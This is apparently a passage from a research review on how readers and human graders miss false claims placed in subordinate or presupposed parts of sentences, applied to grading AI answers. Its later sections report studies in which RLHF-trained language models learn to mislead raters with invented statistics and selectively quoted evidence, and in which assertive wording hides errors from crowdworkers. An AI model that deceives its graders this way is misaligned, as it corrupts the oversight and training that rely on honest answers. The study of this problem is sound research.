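Processing load also reduces this precision. In *Depth of lexical-semantic processing and sentential load*, Sanford, Sanford and colleagues found that participants noticed fewer changes to a verb in "the professor who the student had recently met" than in "the professor who I had recently met". The first phrase is harder to process because the reader has to keep track of another character.

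A grader who compares an AI answer with a reference answer has a somewhat similar task, because the grader also looks for differences between two texts. The grader has the advantage of seeing both at once, but the texts usually differ in most of their wording, and the grader must decide which differences matter. The text-change results suggest that small differences of meaning in unemphasised parts of an answer would be the hardest to spot.

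### Wrong details in fluent answers

None of these experiments involved AI answers, so applying them to grading is an inference. A fluent answer that stays on topic gives the grader a familiar context, and a wrong detail that fits that context can pass a crude check. In the answer about Marie Curie's notebooks, a prize in literature would stand out even to a grader who didn't know what she won, but a second prize in physics would not. Language models learn to produce words that are likely in their context, so many of their errors probably fit the context too.

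The grader's main task probably matters too. Someone reading an answer to decide whether it is helpful is much like Bohan's students on their first reading, when they were thinking about the news. Graders should catch more false claims if they read the answer a second time just to look for them, though probably far from all.

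## False claims in subordinate clauses: two truth-checking experiments

In 1985 the psychologist Linda Baker gave students a passage about how governors win over legislators. One sentence mentioned that Ronald Reagan, "as governor of Montana", used to invite legislators to his home. Most of the students knew that Reagan had been governor of California, but only 24% noticed the error when Baker asked them to underline anything hard to understand. When she warned them that some passages conflicted with what they already knew, 51% noticed it.

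Readers may miss the wrong state just because it fits the story. But it also appears in the introductory phrase of a sentence about the invitations. *Evaluating information for truthfulness* (Baker and Wagner, 1987) tested whether the grammar makes such errors easier to miss. Participants only had to find false facts, much like someone checking an AI answer for accuracy, with no trivia questions to answer or story to follow.

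### Pictures and broken headlights

Two results from the 1970s suggested that people check presupposed content less. Hornby (1974), in *Surface structure and presupposition*, had people listen to a sentence and then showed them a picture for a fraction of a second. One example was the cleft sentence "It is the girl that is riding the bicycle," which presupposes that someone is riding the bicycle and emphasises who it is. People made more mistakes when the picture conflicted with the presupposed part (a girl on a scooter) than when it conflicted with the emphasised part (a boy on a bicycle).

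Loftus and Zanni found a related effect on memory with a much smaller change of wording. According to Loftus (1975), 100 students watched a short film of a car accident and then filled in a questionnaire. Half read questions such as "Did you see the broken headlight?", and the other half read the same questions with "a" instead of "the". The film showed no broken headlight, but students were more likely to report one after reading "the", which presupposes that there was one.

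Neither study is much like grading. Hornby's participants barely had time to see the picture, and they probably looked first for whatever the sentence emphasised. Loftus and Zanni's students had to remember a film, and the false suggestion came from the person questioning them. A grader usually has time to think, and checks claims against general knowledge.

### Single sentences, heard once

Baker and Wagner took pairs of well-known facts about the same topic and changed one word in each pair to make one of the facts false. They tested the statements on 28 students and kept the 36 pairs that these students judged correctly and most confidently. They then combined each pair into a single sentence in two ways. One version had the false statement in the main clause, as in "Hieroglyphics, which is a kind of picture writing, is usually associated with the Russians." The other had it in the "which"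 clause.

In the first experiment, 32 students listened to 64 recorded sentences. They had to say "false" if any part of a sentence was false, and "true" otherwise. Each student heard 18 sentences with a false main clause and 18 with a false subordinate clause, mixed with true sentences and sentences of other kinds. On average, students caught 16.00 of the 18 false main clauses and 14.59 of the 18 false subordinate clauses, so they missed 11% and 19% respectively. The difference was statistically significant.

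Students are unlikely to have noticed these errors and forgiven them, because the instructions required them to answer "false" even if only a minor detail was wrong. Baker and Wagner do not report how often students wrongly rejected true sentences, so the detection rates may partly reflect a general readiness to say "false". That readiness probably does not explain the difference between the clauses, because both versions had the same structure and contained the same facts, so students would have rejected both more often.

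The main clause always came last, so another possible explanation was that a false fact there was fresher in the listener's mind. Baker and Wagner thought this unlikely, since students rarely took more than seven seconds to hear a sentence and respond, and a separate group could easily repeat each sentence word for word. They designed their second experiment partly to test the explanation.

### Paragraphs, read at leisure

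This time 63 students read 20 paragraphs, averaging 95 words, at their own pace and could reread them as much as they liked. They had to underline anything false and explain what was wrong with it. Fourteen of the paragraphs contained one of the test sentences, and the other six contained either two false facts or none, so that students could not count on finding exactly one false fact in each.

To test the effect of position, Baker and Wagner gave 30 of the students versions in which "and" joined the two facts. The halves of such a sentence have equal grammatical weight, but one still comes before the other. The remaining 33 students read versions with a "which" clause. Baker and Wagner report these detection rates:

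| Where the false fact appeared | Example | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate clause, early in the sentence | "Hieroglyphics, which is usually associated with the Russians, is a kind of picture writing." | 69% |
| Main clause, late in the sentence | "Hieroglyphics, which is a kind of picture writing, is usually associated with the Russians." | 80% |
| First half of an "and" sentence | "Hieroglyphics is usually associated with the Russians and is a kind of picture writing." | 78% |
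| Second half of an "and" sentence | "Hieroglyphics is a kind of picture writing and is usually associated with the Russians." | 79% |

Students did not miss more errors in the first half of the "and" sentences than in the second, so early position alone cannot explain the lower rate for subordinate clauses. Position also made little difference in a 1997 Dutch experiment listed in Büttner's table of earlier research. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans put a wrong word that resembled the right one near the front or the end of a statement, and people missed it 25.3% of the time near the front and 24.2% near the end.

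Baker and Wagner's evidence for a special effect of subordinate clauses is only moderately strong. The difference between the two kinds of sentence barely reached statistical significance, and different students read each kind. The subordinate clause was also always in the middle of the sentence. Syrett and Koev found that people more readily accept a direct "No" as a denial of a clause when the clause comes at the end, so a false clause there may be easier to catch.

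### Did readers skip the clause?

Perhaps readers passed over the "which" clause because it looked unimportant. To check, Baker and Wagner followed the paragraphs with multiple-choice questions, such as whether hieroglyphics were used by the Russians, the Egyptians or the American colonists. For each question, students gave both the answer they believed to be correct and the answer the paragraph had given.

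When tested afterwards, students correctly identified what they had read 92% of the time for subordinate clauses and 89% for main clauses, with similar figures for the "and" sentences. They had missed at least 31% of the errors in subordinate clauses but failed to recognise only 8% of them in the memory test. Even if all those memory failures involved missed errors, students could still pick out the false fact in roughly three-quarters of the cases they had missed, though a few of these may have been lucky guesses. Baker and Wagner accept that a harder memory test might have shown some difference between the clauses, but students had clearly taken in most of the false claims they failed to question.

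Baker and Wagner used the students' other set of answers as the knowledge check. If a student underlined five of seven false facts and knew the truth about only one of the other two, the score was five out of six. This correction is useful but imperfect. Students took the check after reading the false facts, so some who had known the truth about the Egyptians may have believed the paragraph and then been counted as ignorant. That would make the reported miss rates too low. Others may have guessed the right answer from the three options, which would make the rates too high.

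False alarms matter more in this experiment than in the first, because students marked phrases instead of judging whole sentences. They may have been more inclined to underline phrases in main clauses, whether or not those phrases were false. Baker and Wagner could have tested this by counting the true statements that students underlined in each kind of clause, but they don't report those counts.

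### Moving Moses into focus

Baker and Wagner also used their results to revisit an explanation of the Moses illusion. Erickson and Mattson had considered whether people miss the wrong name because the question directs their attention to the number of animals. They rejected this explanation because people also missed the wrong name in the statement "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark". Baker and Wagner replied that readers may still take the number of animals to be the point of that statement and treat Moses as old information.

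Brédart and Modolo tested the idea directly in 1988, using cleft sentences in French. Some participants judged sentences like "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark", which emphasises the wrong name. Others judged sentences like "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark", which presupposes that Moses took some animals. According to Büttner, people missed 9.2% of the errors when the sentence emphasised the wrong name and 34.1% when it emphasised something else.

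This gap is much larger than the one Baker and Wagner found, but there is reason to doubt its size. The sentences that emphasised another word usually had a more complicated structure, which may have made them harder to check. Büttner describes a 1989 follow-up by Brédart and Docquier that avoided this problem by keeping the grammar the same and putting either the wrong name or another word in underlined capitals. People missed 13.5% of the errors when the wrong name was emphasised and 31.7% when another word was.

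The other objection applies to both studies. Kamas and colleagues point out that Brédart and Modolo used no matching true sentences, such as "It was Noah who took two animals of each kind on the Ark." Some of the gain may have come from participants suspecting any name that stood out, as happened in Kamas and colleagues' own experiments with capital letters. Emphasis therefore probably helps less than the French experiments suggest.

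Some errors are much easier to spot than others, even when both are stated as background. Raposo and Marques (2013), in *The contribution of fronto-parietal regions to sentence comprehension*, had 17 people judge cleft sentences in a brain scanner. Every false sentence had its error in the presupposed part. Some errors were near misses, as in a sentence about the stepmother who tried to kill Cinderella (it should be Snow White) with a poisoned apple. Participants missed 60% of these even when they knew the right answer. Other errors were blatant, such as the claim that hunters killed Bambi's mother on a beach. Participants judged 77% of those sentences correctly, about the same as for true sentences (81%). They had only 4.5 seconds for each sentence, and the experiment had no versions with the error in the emphasised part, so it can't show how much harder an error is to spot when it is presupposed.

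### An experiment with the opposite result

In an earlier experiment, people caught more errors when the wording treated them as old information. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, asked 94 students to search short texts for contradictions, which were always between the last two sentences. In a text about politics, for example, the next-to-last sentence described frequent changes in voters' preferences. The last sentence either treated stability as old information, by offering an explanation for "this stability" in their opinions, or presented it as new, by ending with the conclusion that confusion was "thus stabilizing political opinions".

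Students caught 72 of 94 contradictions (77%) when the wording presented them as old information, and 50 of 94 (53%) when it presented them as new. In Glenberg and colleagues' explanation, people who read "this stability" look back for the stability it refers to and find that the text has just described the opposite. They have no reason to look back when information is presented as new, so they add it to what they have read without comparing the two.

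Baker and Wagner replied that the two tasks require different comparisons. Glenberg and colleagues' students had to compare two sentences in the same text, and words like "this" prompted them to do so. Baker and Wagner's students had to compare a sentence with what they already knew about the world, and nothing in a "which" clause prompts that. This is plausible, but neither team tested both kinds of error on the same readers.

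The texts may also explain part of the result. In one, about the falling value of the dollar, the next-to-last sentence said that cheaper exports increased foreign demand. The last sentence in the "old information" version directly contradicted this by referring to "this limited foreign demand". The "new information" version said that manufacturers had cut their stocks, which slowed deliveries and so limited foreign demand. A reader could reasonably take this to mean that low prices raised demand and slow deliveries then limited it, so some of the students who reported no contradiction may have reconciled the two sentences this way.

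Both results could apply to AI answers. Suppose an answer says that Marie Curie won her 1911 prize in chemistry and later refers to "this second physics prize". The word "this" may prompt a grader to reread the earlier sentence and notice the error. If the answer never mentions chemistry, the grader has to recall that fact, which is the situation Baker and Wagner studied.

### How large the effect is

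In Baker and Wagner's paragraphs, readers were 11 percentage points less likely to catch a false fact in a subordinate clause than in a main clause. In the spoken sentences, the gap was 8 points. These are rough estimates, since each of the 33 readers who saw "which" clauses saw only seven false facts in each position. But the two experiments gave fairly similar results, despite using different tasks.

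The effect is modest in one sense, because readers still caught more than two-thirds of the errors in subordinate clauses. But out of every 100 false facts, they would have missed about 20 in main clauses and 31 in subordinate ones, an increase of about half. They would probably have missed most of those 31 in a main clause too, so on these figures, turning every background claim into a plain statement would prevent only about a third of the misses.

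Even in main clauses, students missed 20% of the falsehoods, although they knew that some facts were false, had no other task than to find them, and could reread short paragraphs on familiar subjects. Longer texts are probably harder. When Glenberg and colleagues put two introductory paragraphs before the one with the contradiction, students caught 51% of contradictions instead of 79%. They also made slightly more false objections to the same part of the error-free texts, so the drop was not simply due to a greater reluctance to object. Adding the paragraphs reduced detection more than putting false claims in subordinate clauses did in Baker and Wagner's experiments.

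Baker and Wagner expected subordinate clauses to hide errors even better in ordinary reading, when people are not looking for them. That seems likely for graders focused mainly on whether an answer is helpful, but the two experiments can't confirm it because every participant was looking for errors. Any effect of an 11-point gap on training also depends on how closely human raters check answers in practice.

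Baker and Wagner varied only the grammar. Their paragraphs did not answer anyone's question, and they wrote each one so that both facts in the test sentence were relevant to the topic. In an AI answer, a false claim can also be background because the user asked about something else. More recent experiments on at-issue content examine this kind of background. A 1982 study by Baker and Anderson gives some reason to expect an effect there too, because readers were more likely to notice contradictions in a paragraph's main ideas than in its details.

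## False claims the question did not ask about: experiments of 2025 and 2026

A presupposed claim usually differs from an asserted one in two ways: its grammar presents it as settled, and it is rarely what anyone asked about. In *Are Presuppositions Really Misleading?*, Giunta, Mazzarella and Domaneschi (2025) examined which of these differences makes people check presupposed claims less.

Earlier experiments often changed both whether a detail was presupposed and whether the question was about it. Loftus showed people a film with no school bus in it, then asked some of them "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" and others "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A week later, people who had answered the first question were more likely to say that there had been a bus. Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2025), in *Presupposition: accepted information or embraced beliefs?*,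 object that the first question is about the children and the second is about the bus. The bus would be easier to overlook in the first question whether or not the wording presupposed it.

### The policeman's question

Giunta, Mazzarella and Domaneschi's task can separate the two explanations because a question comes before the false claim. *At-Issueness in Misinformation Detection*, a preregistered follow-up for a 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, adapted this task. Participants read a brief crime report, then a dialogue between a policeman and an informant, and judged whether the informant's answer was true. Six of the twelve answers contained false information.

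The researchers varied the policeman's question to make the false claim either the main point or background. In an invented example, the report describes a thief who stole a painting and escaped in a white van, and the informant says, "The thief drove off with a painting in a red van." The van's colour is the main point if the policeman asked about it, but background if he asked what the thief took, which the informant answered correctly.

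The follow-up reports that people in both the original experiment and the new one detected false information faster and more accurately when it was at issue. The follow-up had 400 participants, and its abstract describes a major drop in accuracy for background falsehoods (p < .001). The abstract gives no detection rates, so we can't compare the drop with the 11-point gap that Baker and Wagner found for subordinate clauses. But the researchers created the difference through the policeman's question, so the grammar of the informant's answer is unlikely to explain it.

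Giunta, Mazzarella and Domaneschi also examined the reliability of the source. Peters, Çapar and colleagues (2025), in *The weight of words*, mention that the effect of wording depends on how reliable the source is, but they attribute this to the paper by Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues, which did not vary reliability. They also don't give the direction or size of the effect, so their remark is little help in predicting how carefully people check a source they trust.

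A participant who called an answer true may still have noticed the error. Someone who knew the policeman wanted to learn what the thief took might notice the wrong colour but accept the answer because it was right about the painting. The follow-up measured accuracy and response time, which do not separate these participants from those who missed the error. Even participants who correctly rejected an answer took longer when the falsehood was background. They may have needed the extra time to find the error or to decide whether it counted.

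### Readers working in a second language

Half of the 400 participants were not native speakers of the test's language. The researchers expected reading to take these participants more effort, and considered two possible effects. With less attention to spare, they might focus on whatever answers the question, which would widen the gap between how often they catch false claims in the main point and in the background. Or they might have trouble using sentence structure to tell which part answers the question, and so check everything about equally.

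Non-native readers were slower, but they detected slightly more falsehoods than native speakers overall (p = .029). The researchers suggest that the difficulty of reading in a foreign language made these readers think more analytically, which is similar to Song and Schwarz's explanation for the effect of a hard-to-read font. Alternatively, people who volunteer for studies in a foreign language may be unusually careful readers.

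The researchers then split the non-native readers at a score of 70 out of 100 on a vocabulary test. Readers above the cut-off were the most accurate group and, like native speakers, did clearly better when the falsehood was at issue. Readers below it showed no significant difference between the two conditions.

The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and the low-scoring group may have been too small to reveal a difference, so the result does not establish that weaker readers check background claims as carefully as main points. Low scorers did about as well as native speakers on falsehoods that were at issue, so a smaller gap, if real, would mean that they caught more of the background ones than native speakers did. But the high scorers had the best overall accuracy, which gives developers no reason to prefer raters with a weaker command of the language.

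### Combs in a cartoon

Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues compared presuppositions with assertions in an experiment without a questioner. They analysed the responses of 86 Italian adults, who watched a cartoon of about two and a half minutes in which a cat causes trouble in a bathroom. The adults then heard 20 recorded sentences about the cartoon, including six test sentences with a false detail, and answered "true", "false" or "I don't know" to each.

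In the cartoon the cat chews some toothbrushes and dislikes them, but no combs appear. Each participant heard about the combs in one of these forms, with capitals for the stressed words:

- Asserted: "There were COMBS, and the cat didn't like THEM."
- Presupposed, without stress: "The CAT did not like the combs."
- Presupposed, with stress: "The cat did not like the COMBS."

Stress matters here because speakers normally put it on the focus, the part of a sentence that says something about its topic. Some linguists argue that stressing a presupposed phrase turns it into a secondary main point. If people miss presuppositions because they are not prominent, stress should therefore help. Half of the test sentences used "when" clauses in place of phrases with "the", such as "When the cat scratches its nose, the master is singing in the shower." (The cat never scratches its nose.)

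A correct response scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong response scored −1. A week later, participants judged plain assertions of the same false details, such as "There were combs", without seeing the cartoon again. The table gives the estimated difference in score compared with falsehoods that participants had first heard as assertions.

| How participants first heard the falsehood | Same day | One week later |
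|---|---|---|
| Phrase with "the", unstressed | −0.33 | −0.18 |
| Phrase with "the", stressed | −0.31 | −0.02 |
| "When" clause, unstressed | −0.19 | −0.24 |
| "When" clause, stressed | −0.26 | −0.22 |

A difference of −0.33 would result if 16 out of every 100 responses switched from right to wrong. On the same day, presupposed falsehoods did worse than asserted ones in every row, although the estimate for unstressed "when" clauses is too small to be convincing by itself. Stress made little difference.

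### Does wording matter by itself?

The cartoon experiment suggests that wording has some effect beyond prominence, since participants missed the combs about as often whether or not the speaker stressed them. I would not put much weight on this, because only the asserted version gives the combs their own clause. Stress on one word is also probably a weaker signal of what matters than a direct question from a policeman.

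The response options are also a problem. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether sentences such as "The king of France is bald" are false. Some hold that this one isn't, because it takes for granted a king who does not exist and so makes no proper claim. A participant who noticed that the cartoon had no combs could have had the same trouble with "The cat did not like the combs", and might have chosen "I don't know" or even "true". Such responses would lower the score for presuppositions even though the participant had been paying attention.

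The evidence therefore better supports the explanation that people miss a false claim because no question asked about it than the explanation that they miss it because of its grammar. Changing the policeman's question alone reduced detection, while the sentences used to test the effect of grammar also differed in other ways. Presuppositions do mislead people, but perhaps largely because speakers tend to presuppose things that nobody asked about.

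For AI answers, this means the user's question should affect which errors a grader catches. The false claim that Curie won a second physics prize should be easier to miss in an answer about her notebooks than in one about her prizes, even if it is stated as a plain assertion. Rewriting background claims as separate statements would then help less than one might expect, because it leaves the question unchanged.

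### Accepting a claim and believing it

Listeners can go along with a presupposition without believing it. On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of accommodation, they only need to treat it as true for the conversation. Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues retested participants a week later to see whether they had also come to believe the false details.

Phrases with "the" seemed to lose their effect if the speaker stressed them, but "when" clauses kept theirs with or without stress. Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues propose that accommodation consists of two processes, accepting a claim for now and adding it to one's beliefs. They suggest that people can separate the two for something simple, such as the existence of combs, but not for something more complex, such as an event.

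They call this interpretation speculative, and the statistical evidence for it is weak. A week later, stressed and unstressed phrases with "the" did not differ significantly (p = .30), and even the difference between the unstressed phrases and assertions was only a trend (p = .09). The evidence for "when" clauses was stronger (p = .02 without stress and p = .04 with it).

The scores themselves are more worrying than the differences between them. For phrases with "the", wrong answers outnumbered right ones in every case, even when the speaker had originally stated the falsehood outright. Participants averaged −0.31 after an unstressed presupposition and −0.16 after a stressed one, and the estimates imply about −0.14 after an assertion. Some participants may have forgotten what the cat chewed, and the experiment had no group that first heard about the combs a week later, so we can't tell how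 much the original sentences contributed. But if hearing a falsehood makes people believe it, a rater who grades many answers on one subject could carry an error from one answer to the next.

In *Presupposition, assertion, and epistemic vigilance across development*, Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2026) tested 7-year-olds, 10-year-olds and adults with short videos and spoken sentences. At every age, people were more likely to accept a falsehood as true if the speaker presupposed it. When the presupposition was also the topic of the sentence, 10-year-olds were more susceptible than adults, and 7-year-olds may have been too. The abstract gives no rates. The age difference suggests that people get better at checking presuppositions that are the topic of a sentence, though adults still don't do it reliably.

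### Some triggers hide claims better than others

Not every presupposition is persuasive. Peters and colleagues gave 200 people five short stories, including one about the Nazca lines, huge pre-Inca drawings on a plain in Peru. The story either stated that the lines had served as a solar calendar or presupposed it through one of four triggers. Readers then rated the sentence that the lines "were used as a kind of calendar" from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

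Peters and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if a claim's credibility differs from an assertion's than if it does not. Readers found a claim about as credible as an assertion when the claim followed a verb such as "know" or "be aware" (Bayes factor 0.33) or appeared in a conditional such as "If the Nazca lines had not served as a solar calendar" (0.31). Claims that depended on "again" or "anymore" were 12 points less credible than assertions (Bayes factor almost 700). Claims that depended on change-of-state verbs such as "continue" were 6 points less credible, but the evidence for this difference was weak (2.3).

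These results seem to conflict with the cartoon experiment, in which presupposing a falsehood helped it pass, but the two experiments measured different things. People who had seen the cartoon could reject the combs, while few readers of the story could have known how a pre-Inca people used the lines, so their ratings mostly show how much they trusted the text. The wording of the "again" and "anymore" sentences may also have mattered. The published examples are negative, such as the statement that the lines "did not serve as a solar calendar anymore", and a quick reader could take that as evidence against the calendar. A second experiment with 204 people found that credibility depends on the combination of the trigger and this kind of surrounding construction.

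In the first experiment, readers who knew something about the topic were less likely to accept false claims, whether the text asserted or presupposed them (Bayes factor 8.9). This is encouraging for expert raters, but it doesn't establish whether expertise helps more with asserted claims or presupposed ones.

Credibility varied with the trigger, so an experiment that uses only one trigger is weak evidence about background claims in general. Phrases with "the" deserve the most attention in AI answers because they are so common and hid errors in the cartoon experiment. For example, an answer that mentions "the 2019 recall of the drug" suggests, in ordinary grammar, that a recall took place.

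### Less attention or more effort?

According to Lombardi Vallauri (2016), in *The “exaptation” of linguistic implicit strategies*, a presupposition signals to listeners that they need not process it thoroughly, which saves them effort if they already know it. A speaker can exploit this signal by presupposing something new and doubtful.

The brain measurements that show extra effort for presuppositions are hard to explain on this account. Lombardi Vallauri (2021), in *Presupposition, attention and cognitive load*, attributes the effort to a mismatch between information that is new to listeners and a sentence that presents it as known. Repairing the mismatch would use attention that listeners need for judging the claim.

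This idea is reasonable, and it predicts that readers will miss a presupposed falsehood more easily when the repair is harder or when they have less attention to spare. None of the experiments in this section set out to test that prediction, but several provide some evidence, and it doesn't favour the prediction. The least proficient second-language readers presumably had the least attention to spare, yet they showed no significant loss on background claims. In the cartoon experiment, "when" clauses conveyed more complex information than phrases with "the", but they did not cause a larger drop on the same day. Although Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues cite evidence that verbs such as "know" take more effort than some other triggers, Peters and colleagues found that readers gave no more credence to claims after such verbs than to assertions.

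Each of these comparisons has a weakness. The policeman's question changes what is at issue, but that does not necessarily create a mismatch to repair. Most readers of the Nazca story had nothing to check the claim against. A proper test would record brain activity and truth judgements for the same sentences, to see whether people miss more errors in the presuppositions that take the most effort to process.

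Lombardi Vallauri writes in *Un approccio cognitivo alla presupposizione persuasiva* (2026) that behavioural experiments confirm that presuppositions take less effort to process, but that neurophysiological evidence is still lacking. The claim about behavioural experiments seems too strong to me. The experiments on missed errors measure what people fail to report, and people can fail to report an error even in a sentence they have worked hard on. A simpler explanation is that people first check the part of an answer that responds to the question, and some stop there. That would account for both the lower accuracy and the slower correct responses in the informant task, however much effort presuppositions take.

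### From an informant to an AI answer

In the informant task, as in grading, one person asks a question, another answers it, and a third, the participant, judges the answer against a text that contains the facts. Here that text is a crime report, which serves as the reference answer. Participants have no need to spare anyone embarrassment. They also judge the answer as a whole, as many graders do, so a correct main point can distract them from a false detail.

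But a real reference answer seldom covers the side claims. The crime report gave participants the facts they needed, whereas a grader who reads about Curie's notebooks may have to remember or look up what she won in 1911. That adds another way to miss the error, and the informant task can't show how often graders would think to look up a claim that the question didn't ask about.

The answers in the task were also much simpler to check than AI answers. Each was a single reply in a short dialogue, and half were false, whereas an AI answer may contain one false detail among dozens of true ones. Participants may also have been suspicious of an informant in a police investigation. Fluent, confident AI prose gives graders less reason for suspicion, although those who know that language models make things up may be just as wary. I expect graders to miss more background errors than these participants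 did, but no one has run the informant task with AI answers. Its results for people also may not hold for LLM judges.

AI answers often make background claims about their sources, with phrases such as "according to a 2019 survey", and the user has rarely asked about the survey. *Someone told me*, a paper on how speakers protect their reputations, gives a similar example, in which a person asks about the quality of daycare centres and hears "I don't know exactly, but someone told me the Red Center is better." The question is about the centre's quality, so the listener is unlikely to ask who "someone" was. If graders behave like the participants in the informant task, they will often fail to catch an invented survey.

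## Human raters grading AI answers

People who grade AI answers miss many factual errors, even when they can search the web or are experts in the subject. None of the studies described here varied where the false claim appeared in an answer, so the argument that raters miss falsehoods more often when they are stated as background depends on the reading experiments. The rater studies do show how often raters miss errors of any kind and how training can exploit those misses.

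### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects the errors that raters find. The researchers gave five language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or in an authoritative, persuasive way. The models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers.

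| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers marked the fewest in them. Assuming every error they marked was real, they caught at most about 9% of the faulty assertive answers, 21% of the faulty ordinary ones and 57% of the faulty cautious ones. These figures pool several crowdworkers' verdicts on each answer, so if only one rater noticed an error, the others could outvote them.

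The ceilings are rough because the researchers' sample had only about 60 answers in each style, so the percentages represent around 6 faulty cautious answers and 14 faulty assertive ones. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims, which may have made them easier to check.

Like assertive wording, a presupposition treats a claim as settled. But Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of whole answers, so their result does not show that a confident phrase makes raters miss an error in a particular clause.

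In another experiment, one group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 texts and a different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5. Factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals to answer did. The scorers may have overlooked the errors or thought them unimportant. Raters also agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind of error. Their agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

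Raters' overall opinion of an answer seems to affect how they judge its facts. When Hosking and colleagues paired an answer with the wrong question, raters marked it as less factual, although its facts had not changed and they had been instructed to judge facts separately. If this also works in the other direction, a good main point could make raters less suspicious of the details.

### Training on raters' approval

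Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared answers from the same models before and after RLHF, which trains models on human judgements. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge whether the model's program was correct, and could run it.

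Training the models made raters more likely to approve their wrong answers, though it barely improved the models' performance on the tasks. On the reading questions, approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on the general preferences of chatbot users. For wrong programs, approval rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

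Raters used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they did not become lazier. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers instead of on predicted human approval, and those models misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem and that RLHF does not inevitably lead models to mislead raters.

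The trained models often supported wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence. One rater agreed with a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up. This is somewhat like missing a false background claim, since the rater was judging the answer and the statistics only supported it. But the answer was also wrong, so raters were missing errors in the main point.

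The time limit probably explains part of the high miss rate, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), too much to read in full in three minutes. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem instead of training on human ratings. They chose this reward because they had seen raters rely on a few simple tests.

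### More time and more expertise

Google DeepMind gave raters an easier task in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 475 online workers checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, judging one marked sentence at a time. They could search the web. Individual workers were right about 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, but it did worse than the majority vote on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest (60.5% against 71.3%).

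In a later round, when the same pool of workers had more practice, individual accuracy rose to 82.7%. Workers had also slowed down, from about 25 sentences an hour to an average of 13 across the later experiments, so some of the improvement may have come from spending more time on each sentence.

These accuracy figures count two kinds of error, false sentences that workers accepted and true ones that they rejected, so they don't show how often workers caught a false sentence. Marking a sentence also draws the rater's attention to it, which makes the rater less likely to miss a false remark than in a full answer. The rater could still miss one in a subordinate clause of the marked sentence.

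Jain and colleagues' data might be enough to test whether raters miss more errors in subordinate clauses than in main clauses. They collected about 10,500 ratings in the first round, and someone could sort the false sentences by which kind of clause contains the error. If the ratings were independent, about 250 for each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the 11 points in Baker and Wagner's paragraphs. The test would need more than that because several workers judged each sentence and some sentences are harder than others, so the ratings aren't independent.

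Expertise does not solve the problem. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists who had published in the relevant field to check research reports that AI systems had written in response to the specialists' own questions. Each specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident about out of six, and knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests.

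The hidden tests were 143 claims with known answers. Huang and colleagues had inserted errors into 120 of them, for example by reversing cause and effect or removing a qualification. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the claims correctly, although someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. They misjudged about 56 claims, and only 23 of the 143 were sound, so they must have accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 faulty claims (28% to 47%).

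The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed verdicts from AI systems, so they were able to recognise many of the errors. The original task was much harder than checking an ordinary chatbot answer because it could require comparing several scientific papers. The specialists had to reject a sentence if any part of it was unsupported, so errors in side remarks counted, but Huang and colleagues did not compare these with errors in main points.

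### Where the errors are

A summary should be easier to check, since the source text contains everything the rater needs. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that human annotators had labelled as consistent with their sources. A language model suggested possible errors, and people who reviewed the suggestions found factual inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries (26%).

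Raters also disagree about which parts of a text are wrong. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same summaries. In one set they marked similar numbers of errors (176 and 154), but each person's marks matched only about a third of the other's. The measure was lenient, counting overlapping marks as a match even when the two disagreed about the type of error. In another set, the overlap was 28%.

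Some of this disagreement arises because annotators mark things that are not errors. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) checked 108 marks by human annotators and judged only 45.3% of them correct, although the crowdworkers had passed a qualification task. The study also covered propaganda techniques, and some annotators may have marked the right passage but chosen the wrong category. Still, a study of background claims in AI answers would need to count the false alarms in each kind of clause, which Baker and Wagner did not report.

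### Questions about things that do not exist

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) is the closest example of raters judging a presupposed falsehood. Three academics evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds, and two analysts then compared the evaluations with their own. In the final round, some questions were about things that do not exist. The evaluators had to say whether they noticed anything wrong in each answer and, if so, describe the problem.

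One question was about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education that does not exist. The chatbot LeChat began its answer, "The UNESCO Charter on AI Education, adopted in May 2025, introduced several key changes". This sentence presupposes that the charter exists and gives an adoption date in passing. All three evaluators caught the error.

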